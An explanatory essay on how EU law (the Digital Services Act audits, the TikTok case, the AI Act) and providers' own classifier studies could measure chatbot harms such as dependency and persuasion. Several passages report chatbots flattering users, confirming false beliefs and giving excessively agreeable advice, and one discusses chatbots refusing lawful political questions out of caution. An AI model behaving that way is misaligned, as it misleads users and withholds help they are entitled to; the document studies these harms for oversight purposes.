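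A board would need the right to obtain the figures on prevalence and heavy use that a good transparency report would contain, and to ask how heavy users are doing months later. The company could run the analysis and let the board's experts check the method and a sample of chats that users had agreed to share, so the board would not need to read everyone's chats. A board should secure this right in its founding agreement, because Meta's Oversight Board has found that later changes need the company's consent.

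## Risk assessments and independent audits under the Digital Services Act

An oversight board learns only what the company agrees to show it, whereas an auditor under the DSA has a legal right to the company's data. The European Commission can demand the same data and impose fines. These powers will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* requires the provider of a designated service to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from the service's design or from the way people use it. It lists four groups of risk: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, civic discourse and public security; and a mixed group that includes public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The provider must judge how severe and likely each risk is, and how its algorithms, rules, advertising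 and use of data affect that risk.

Article 35 then requires providers to choose and implement "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. For example, a chatbot company might retrain its model to flatter people less, or limit how the chatbot uses its memory of personal conversations.

The provider must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this requirement to matter particularly for AI companies, because their products change quickly through model updates and they have little guidance. A more lifelike voice could well have such an impact on people like Jonas, who came to spend three hours a night talking to a chatbot. It is less clear whether a minor update to the model would need its own assessment.

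Article 37 requires the provider to pay an outside firm to audit its compliance once a year. Unless the result is fully positive, the firm recommends changes. The provider then has a month to write an "audit implementation report", which explains how it will carry out each recommendation or why it will not. Article 42 requires the provider to publish the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit and the implementation report. It may cut confidential material from the public versions, but it must send the Commission and the national regulator the full text and its reasons for the cuts.

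The Commission can at any point demand information from the provider and the auditor, inspect offices, and order the provider to open its databases and explain its algorithms. If the Commission suspects a breach, it sends preliminary findings to the provider, which can respond. In a final decision, the Commission can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also close a case by making the provider's promises binding, or order interim measures if users face serious and urgent harm.

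### When the public will see ChatGPT's reports

The first assessment is due in January 2027, but the public may not see it until about April 2028. Under Article 42, the provider has three months after receiving the audit report to publish both the report and the assessment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, allows a year from the start of the duties to complete the first one. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* gives matching limits of 16 months from designation for the audit and three more for publication.

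| Latest date | What OpenAI must have ready | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | First risk assessment | Commission and national regulator |
| March 2027 | First moderation statistics on the six-monthly schedule | Public |
| January 2028 | Second risk assessment and first audit report | Commission and national regulator |
| April 2028 | First risk assessment, measures, audit report and response to the auditor | Public |

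If OpenAI and its auditor use all the time the law allows, the public will first read about the risks of early 2027 about 15 months later, when OpenAI will probably have replaced the models concerned. Regulators get the documents without this delay, so it mainly affects researchers, journalists and users.

### The TikTok case

A risk assessment suits a chatbot better than a notice or an appeal does, because nobody has to find an illegal message first. An assessment could include Jonas's friendly, lawful conversations as part of a pattern of heavy night-time use, provided that the designation covers plain chat. It could include Marta's question to a chatbot about a tram referendum under civic discourse. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that, in all four groups of risk, ChatGPT raises concerns comparable to those raised by services the Commission had already designated.

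The Commission has already applied Articles 34 and 35 to addictive design. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' well-being and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. A chatbot provider holds the same kind of data, in which Jonas's use would stand out.

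The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards weak because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls took time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. By the same reasoning, a break reminder that Jonas can close with one tap at one in the morning would be a weak safeguard.

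A second set of findings, on 24 July, concerned the safety of minors' accounts (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). A third followed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. An equivalent demand on a chatbot company might be to stop treating longer conversations as a reason to favour one model version over another.

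The November case also shows how a risk assessment can go wrong. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 report that repeated viewing could harm people even when every video followed its rules. Its main safeguard was a system that breaks up runs of similar videos. But to support its claim that the remaining risk was "Medium", TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't measure whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme. Isola also points out that TikTok reported how many people adopted its user controls without showing that the controls had any effect. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it rated the risk of dependency by counting blocked messages about suicide.

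TikTok disputes all this. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", and the company described the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings were still preliminary in November. The Commission opened the investigation in 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), so it took about two years to reach even a provisional view on addictive design.

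The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. TikTok could switch off infinite scroll without changing its videos, but Jonas keeps talking partly because the chatbot's replies are warm, and some users value that warmth without being harmed by it. The Commission could draw on extensive research into scrolling and compulsive use, while research on long-term chatbot use is much newer.

### How auditors must work

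The audit regulation requires auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, defined as a high but not absolute level of confidence, about every duty. It does not provide for the weaker "limited" assurance that auditors sometimes offer in other fields, in which they report only that nothing they saw suggested a problem. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

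Before the audit starts, the provider must describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to staff, premises, algorithms and test environments. Auditors may test a system in a simulation or on the live service, and may try to make it fail. The regulation's recitals mention "chat functionalities" based on large language models as something an auditor might have to examine.

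The recitals encourage auditors to test algorithms, but the binding articles require it only when auditors have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. Auditors must always test the provider's internal controls, but one who is satisfied with OpenAI's documentation on emotional reliance might never test ChatGPT in a long conversation.

The rules on Article 35 require auditors to judge whether the provider's measures are effective, in part by comparing how it addressed the risks before and after it introduced those measures. Counting how many users saw a break reminder would not satisfy that requirement, because the count would be the same if everybody ignored the reminder.

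### What the audits have found

Most large services have formally failed their audits. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 services were audited in the first round, in 2024, and that every audit report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services with published audits received a negative opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, received a fully positive opinion.

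The audit firm KPMG (2026) reports much better results for the same round. It found that 79% of opinions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% the year before. These must be conclusions on individual duties, since nearly all the overall opinions were negative. The two sets of figures can both be right because one failed duty is enough to fail the whole audit.

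Neither set of results measures how much harm a service does, so Stripchat's favorable results do not establish that it is the safest large service in Europe. The fall in negative conclusions is also hard to interpret, because platforms may have complied better, chosen easier benchmarks or hired more lenient auditors.

X replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after a critical audit. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI was more critical than its peers and reached unfavourable findings even on duties the Commission was already investigating. To limit conflicts of interest, Article 37 bars an auditor from selling the provider related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, auditing it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. But these rules do not stop a provider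 from dropping a firm whose findings it dislikes. A regulator could remove the resulting pressure on auditors by assigning them, even if providers still paid the bill.

FTI seems to have been unusual in judging matters under investigation. KPMG observes that Commission investigations still constrain the overall conclusions. If auditors decline to judge matters wherever the Commission has opened a case, their reports will be least useful on the most disputed questions.

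Benchmarks are a deeper problem for chatbots. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) draws attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves, a practice encouraged by the regulation's requirement that auditors base their criteria on the provider's own. If OpenAI set itself the goal of showing a break reminder to 95% of users after two hours, an auditor who found that 97% had seen one could record a pass, even if hardly anyone took a break. The auditor could criticise the benchmark, but under the regulation a provider that meets a poor benchmark can still get a "positive with comments" opinion.

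Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of 19 designated services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* concludes that the risk reports published in November 2025 showed no substantive progress in how companies understand and address risks to elections and civic discourse. A chatbot's slanted answer about a tram referendum is a risk of this kind, and it is subtler than most that platforms have had to consider.

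Companies can redact their public reports, which makes the risk assessments and audits harder for outsiders to check. A company can reasonably withhold details of a filter that people might use to evade it, but readers need to know a test's threshold to judge how demanding the test was. TikTok's public report, for example, does not say how many similar videos in a row its system allows.

Others see more value in the reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Tech Policy Press) called the first round a step forward in accountability, and *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes the second-round reports as rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks they may pose to society. The TikTok case supports this view. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports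 that the Commission used TikTok's own risk reports in its investigation, and that officials said the company had identified some of the problems itself but not analysed them properly. A company that has written down a risk can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it, so lawyers may start advising companies to write down less.

### What an auditor would need

An audit of a chatbot for dependency or persuasion would need a definition of the harm, a way to measure it, a threshold, a comparison and access to logs. The DSA guarantees the access and requires a comparison, but it does not specify the definition, the measure or the threshold. The table gives one possible version of such an audit.

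| | Dependency | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Two months of heavy use, together with lost sleep, neglected relationships or failed attempts to cut down | A slant that the user did not ask for and would object to, or that serves an advertiser or the provider |
| Measure | Hours and night-time use from logs, plus a survey of users | Ratings of replies to matched questions, by people on both sides of the issue |
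| Threshold | A maximum share of users, and a maximum rise after an update | A maximum gap in how well the model presents each side |
| Comparison | Similar users with and without a given feature or safeguard | The same question with different user histories, and with advertising on and off |
| Logs | Months of usage times, model versions and reminders shown | The questions people actually ask, with the earlier messages and stored memories that shape the replies |

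Heavy use alone does not establish dependency, so the definition also includes signs of harm, most of which only the user can report. A survey has its own errors, but its questions would at least be about the harm itself.

The threshold should be set carefully because even a small percentage of a huge service's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's latest count of EU search users is 185.6 million, so if 0.2% of them met the definition, that would be about 370,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain only about two such people. An auditor would have to include many more heavy users in the sample and correct for this when estimating the total. The audit regulation allows this, since auditors choose their samples without interference from the provider and should take account of minors and vulnerable groups.

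Comparing use before and after a change could mislead. If OpenAI introduced stronger reminders in March, evening use might fall in April because the weather had improved. OpenAI could get more reliable evidence by giving the reminders to a random half of users first and comparing the two halves. It would have to plan this long before the audit and keep the relevant logs.

To test for persuasion, an auditor could put Marta's question to the model hundreds of times, mentioning high rent in half the conversations and a long commute in the other half. Comparing the answers would show whether the model emphasized costs whenever rent came up. Unlike an outside board, the auditor could use logs to find out which local votes people were asking about.

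Advertising is simpler to test. Slaughter and May reports that OpenAI has said ads in ChatGPT do not influence its answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that the company will have to cover its advertising system in the risk assessment. An auditor could ask for advice on running shoes with and without a shoe company's ads in the system. If the advice consistently favoured the advertiser, the auditor could call it a failure without a theory of political fairness. The test would not show how many people bought the shoes because of the advice.

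OpenAI will set the first thresholds unless someone else does. Article 35 lets the Commission issue guidelines on specific risks after a public consultation, and the audit regulation requires auditors to take them into account. Chatbot guidelines with even rough figures for night-time use or missed warning signs would give auditors something to use besides the provider's own benchmarks.

### Vague risks and lawful speech

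The DSA lists systemic risks without precisely defining their thresholds. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could cover much ordinary political argument. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover might decide that the safest chatbot is one that avoids politics. A user who asked it a political question about the city's tram would then get a polite refusal and a link to the city's website. Because no official would have ordered the refusal, the user would have no decision to challenge in court.

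Under the Digital Services Act, excessive caution is itself a risk. Article 34 includes negative effects on freedom of expression and information among the risks it lists, and Article 35 requires providers to particularly consider their measures' effects on fundamental rights. Auditors must consider those rights too. A provider that made its chatbot refuse political questions should therefore have to assess what users lost, and an auditor could measure refusals much as the Oversight Board did in its study of political criticism. The Commission's proposed remedies for TikTok also concern scrolling, breaks and recommendations, and do not require it to delete lawful videos.

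This works well for dependency, because a break at two in the morning suppresses no opinion. It works less well for persuasion, where a regulator with the power to fine would be judging whether political answers are fair. The safest approach is probably to check whether the model treats matched questions from opposite sides alike, without judging the substance of its answers. But a model could pass by refusing both sides equally, so auditors would need to report refusals as well as slant.

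### The AI Act's rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

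These conditions are hard to meet in the two running examples. Nobody designed the slant in Marta's answers, and a court might not regard one changed vote as significant harm. The harm to Jonas is more obvious, but friendly conversation is not clearly a manipulative technique. Loneliness may not count as a vulnerability either, since the act's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

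In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code, which OpenAI signed, covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially through long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. A slant that reached thousands of voters might qualify. Emotional dependency is not among the four risks, so a provider would have to identify it as a further risk on its own initiative.

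The code covers the model, while the DSA covers the service built around it. A model can be tested before release to measure how persuasive it is under controlled conditions. But the model alone does not determine how often the app sends notifications, what the app remembers about Jonas or whether an advertiser has paid to appear beside an answer. An auditor of the service can examine all of these, as well as how people use it.

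The law firm Burges Salmon warns in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to connect them. When a designated platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, a provider that manages risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate work, but it also makes the quality of the DSA assessment more important, because a superficial one could weaken scrutiny under both laws.

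The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to companion apps of any size, whether or not they search the web, including those the Commission cannot designate under the DSA. But the ban does not require a yearly audit of how users are faring. A regulator would first have to suspect a particular app and then prove both the manipulative technique and the harm.

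## Measurement by the company of its own conversations

To find out how a chatbot's users are faring, an auditor or regulator has to start with conversations that only the provider holds. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their users' conversations for signs of distress, dependency and distorted beliefs, and published some of the results.

### Classifiers for messages, conversations and histories

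A classifier for this purpose can be a language model given a written question to answer. For one of OpenAI's classifiers, the question is whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the model answers yes, no or unsure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used this classifier and 24 others to look for emotional cues. Five of the 25 check a whole conversation for a broad theme, such as loneliness or possible dependence. If a theme is present, narrower classifiers look for particular signs of it, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot asking personal questions. Running the broad classifiers first saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content.

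Classifying single messages works for statements that are alarming by themselves, such as a user writing that they plan to kill themselves tonight. It is also fast enough to affect the next reply. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, backed by human review.

Other problems show only in the whole conversation. A chatbot that agrees with a user's theory about a neighbour may sound merely polite in any one message, even as the theory grows into a belief in a conspiracy over 60 messages. But longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged wrongly. If one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 will flag almost 10% of harmless conversations with 100 messages. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis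 to adjust for it.

To detect a case like that of Jonas, who came to spend three hours a night talking to a chatbot, a classifier would need to cover his whole history. Any one of his evenings looks like a pleasant chat, but four months of records would show the hours growing and the conversations ending later. The provider can see this without keeping the text. When Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time, they stored only the classifiers' labels, linked to an internal user number.

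### How Clio summarises conversations

Classifiers find only what somebody thought to look for. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns nobody had anticipated, without staff reading the chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

A model first reads each conversation in a sample and records a few features, which the researchers call facets. These might include the language, the number of turns and a short description of the topic. The model has instructions to leave out private information, so it might describe one of Jonas's evening conversations as "user talks about his day after moving to a new city".

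Clio then turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm groups descriptions with similar embeddings into clusters. Jonas's conversation would be in a cluster with others about loneliness and new cities, even if the users had chosen different words.

Next, a model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

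Finally, Clio groups thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings and displays them on a map. An analyst can colour the map by, for example, how fast each cluster is growing, and look more closely at anything odd.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It categorized them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 real conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle.

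Clio can also reveal mistakes in a company's safety classifiers. Anthropic had a model score how concerning conversations were and compared the scores with its safety classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they had flagged only 31% of conversations.

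Clio is poorly suited to studying rare events because it discards small clusters, and it doesn't capture what people do after they close the app. Its summaries can also exaggerate. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, warns outside researchers in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable".

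### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three serious problems in a given week. The table gives its figures.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts |
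| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. It does not seem to have published an update in the 13 months since, although it has replaced the model several times.

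The attachment figure is the closest any provider has come to publishing the prevalence of dependency harm. OpenAI's definition of the concerning pattern includes attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which describes Jonas well. But a weekly share does not show whether a million people each have one bad week or a much smaller number are stuck for months.

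OpenAI also used its definitions to measure the chatbot's behaviour. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses to emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. This estimate is useful to an auditor because it measures something the company can change, but it doesn't show that users became less reliant on the chatbot.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

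In a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues looked at more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to the chatbot aloud. They compared people who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day with a random group of other voice users.

The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. The researchers then narrowed the group to about 6,000 people who mostly spoke English. Most classifiers rarely or never fired for most of these people. They fired regularly for the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

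The researchers also tracked how each heavy user changed from day to day. Emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users but increased for a minority. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or an event in those people's lives, such as a divorce, had caused the increase, so they also ran a randomised trial alongside this study.

### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

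In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for users who let Claude decide whether a partner was a bad person, or asked it to script every message to someone they were dating.

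A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment worse, including the user's vulnerability and their dependence on Claude.

The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often, Claude had enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

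In a smaller share of conversations, the researchers found signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending relationships. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. Signs of harm from distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of harm from actions appeared in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

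The rates are quite uncertain. The screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The main classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement, even though that error would inflate the rates of severe problems.

Anthropic normally keeps Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine whether the rise reflected newer models, a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

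Users also gave these conversations more positive ratings than average. Even people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them tended to be satisfied. A company that relied on ratings to find this harm would therefore tend to miss it, and training its models to earn high ratings might make the harm worse.

A later study shows how such measurements can lead to a remedy without a user having to complain. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. It gave in more often when users argued with it. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pressure and used them to train its next models. In a test based on real conversations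 that had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about relationships half as often as the model before it. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not credit the whole improvement to the new training data.

### Why small error rates matter

All these figures depend on classifiers that make mistakes, and when a problem is rare even an accurate classifier can be badly misleading.

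Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are dependent on its chatbot. Its classifier flags 90% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 1,350 dependent users, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flagged users are dependent.

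If the provider published the raw result, it would report that 1.13% of its users were dependent, more than seven times the true share. A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, that gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%. The numerator removes the expected false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for the cases the classifier missed.

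Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a slight error in estimating their number has a large effect on the estimate of real cases. Suppose the provider assumes a specificity of 99% when it is really 98.9%. The classifier now flags about 12,334 people, and the formula gives 0.26% instead of 0.15%. Dependency seems to have risen by three-quarters, although no user has changed. If the real specificity is 99.1%, the formula gives 0.04%, and most of the dependency seems to have disappeared. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the classifier really catches only 80% of cases, the estimate drops to 0.13%.

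A change of a tenth of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed. A new model may write more warmly, or the chatbot may become popular with teenagers whose jokes the classifier labels as serious. Language also matters, but Phang and colleagues avoided that problem by analysing only English conversations.

An auditor must therefore check the error rates as well as the arithmetic, which is laborious to do directly. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, an auditor would need around 38,000 users known not to be dependent, and the resulting estimate of dependence could still lie anywhere between 0.04% and 0.26%.

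Checking a random sample of the flags is more efficient. If experts examined 2,000 of the 11,335 flagged users and found 240 real cases, the auditor could conclude that the classifier had caught roughly 1,200 to 1,500 dependent people. The 150 it missed are harder to find because they are scattered among almost 989,000 unflagged users, about one in 6,600. The auditor could look first at users who were almost flagged, or at those who reported problems in a survey.

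Even experts will disagree about some cases. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable. It is probably no easier to judge from a chat whether a stranger is dependent.

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but gives no error rates for the classifiers behind its prevalence estimates. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged as emotionally attached, the classifier's false-alarm rate must be at most about 0.15%, far lower than in the example. If OpenAI corrected the figure, readers would need to know how.

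### What dependency and persuasion leave behind

Dependency is partly behavioural, so usage records capture some of it. Besides Jonas's hours, his provider could see whether he ever skips a day and whether he keeps typing after a reminder to take a break. Companies already study use over time for other purposes. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks as time passes.

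A night nurse who chats on her breaks might produce a similar pattern and be well, so the provider would need survey answers too. Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classifier results for about 400 people, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations. But the people in most trouble may be the least likely to answer a survey.

Anthropic's research is less suited to finding someone like Jonas. Sharma and colleagues explain that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could detect dependency only when it showed within one conversation. They found users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, but Jonas never writes anything like that.

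Persuasion may leave no trace in a transcript. Marta's chats about the tram referendum don't show how she would have voted after a fairer account. Sharma and colleagues' ratings would probably place her conversations at the lowest level, because Claude gave several perspectives and she never asked it to decide for her. Anthropic also says in its study of personal guidance that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

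The provider could still look for the slant by comparing real conversations about the referendum where people mentioned their rent with those where they didn't. But people who worry about rent probably also ask more about costs, so some of the difference in the answers would come from their questions. A small city might also have too few such conversations to pass Clio's privacy thresholds. If the provider did find a slant, it would need an experiment to learn whether the slant had changed anyone's opinion.

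### Monitoring intimate conversations

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families. A label such as "possibly suicidal" attached to someone's account is sensitive even if no employee reads the conversation behind it. It could leak, or a court could order the company to hand it over. Users who knew about such labels, including some the chatbot was helping, might stop confiding in it.

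Much of this risk comes from attaching labels to named people, which isn't necessary to estimate prevalence. A provider can label a random sample of conversations, count the labels and delete them. Following users over several months is more intrusive because each user's records must stay linked, so the case for asking their permission is stronger. The users who agree would differ from everyone else, but the provider could compare their hours of use with the overall figures to see by how much.

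A harder problem is that the same tool can serve both research and enforcement. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic has good reasons for this, and has used this version to find networks of accounts producing spam. But users' privacy then depends on the company's rules about who may run which version. Regulators could bar providers from using data collected for prevalence figures in decisions about individual accounts.

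Summaries could also leak private details, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting them from systems like Clio. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of summaries it planned to release. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will improve privacy but also hide more of the small groups in which a harm might first appear.

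### Companies marking their own work

A provider that measures its own product chooses the questions, the definitions and which results to publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic's studies have the added complication that Claude models rated Claude's conversations. A model that tends to flatter may miss flattery in another model's replies.

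Some published results are unflattering to the company. Anthropic reported that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common in its feedback data and that users liked them. But outsiders cannot know what a company has measured and not published.

Anthropic has tried letting outside researchers set the questions. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes studies designed by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by the AI evaluation organisation METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, and the groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also released the aggregate data.

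This answers part of the criticism. The groups could ask what they liked, but Anthropic picked partners it already knew, ran the analysis itself and had the final say on which results to share. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, and separately withheld all the answers to one badly worded question. The researchers never saw a conversation, so they could not check whether Claude had labelled it correctly. For a rare harm, this is the most important check, as the example of the million users shows. An auditor could check the labels on a few thousand conversations in a secure room at the company.

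### What a company must do once it knows

A company that finds harm will face pressure to act on it, so it may prefer not to look for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when disturbing conversations with ChatGPT began to spread, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how common such conversations were.

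Measuring a problem also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. The work on heavy users led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT prompt people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

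The most serious test so far began in June 2025, when OpenAI's systems flagged violent chats by an 18-year-old in Canada. The company banned the account, and staff debated whether to tell the police but did not, according to BingX's *OpenAI weighed police alert in June 2025 after flagged chats*. Police later named the same person as the suspect in a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge that left eight people dead. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police had been a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* says that Canada's AI minister called the failure to report "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team.

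Companies should not pass on every flag. In the example above, 88% of the flagged users did not have the problem. If the classifier had been built to detect violent intent and the provider had reported everyone it flagged, the police would have received the names of almost 10,000 harmless people for every million users.

Weak evidence is enough for a break reminder, but calling the police requires much stronger evidence and a person who has read the conversation. Some responses don't target individual users. For example, if the share of dependent users doubles after an update, the provider can withdraw the update without identifying them.

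Requiring every large provider to measure these harms would also weaken the incentive to avoid looking for them, since a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

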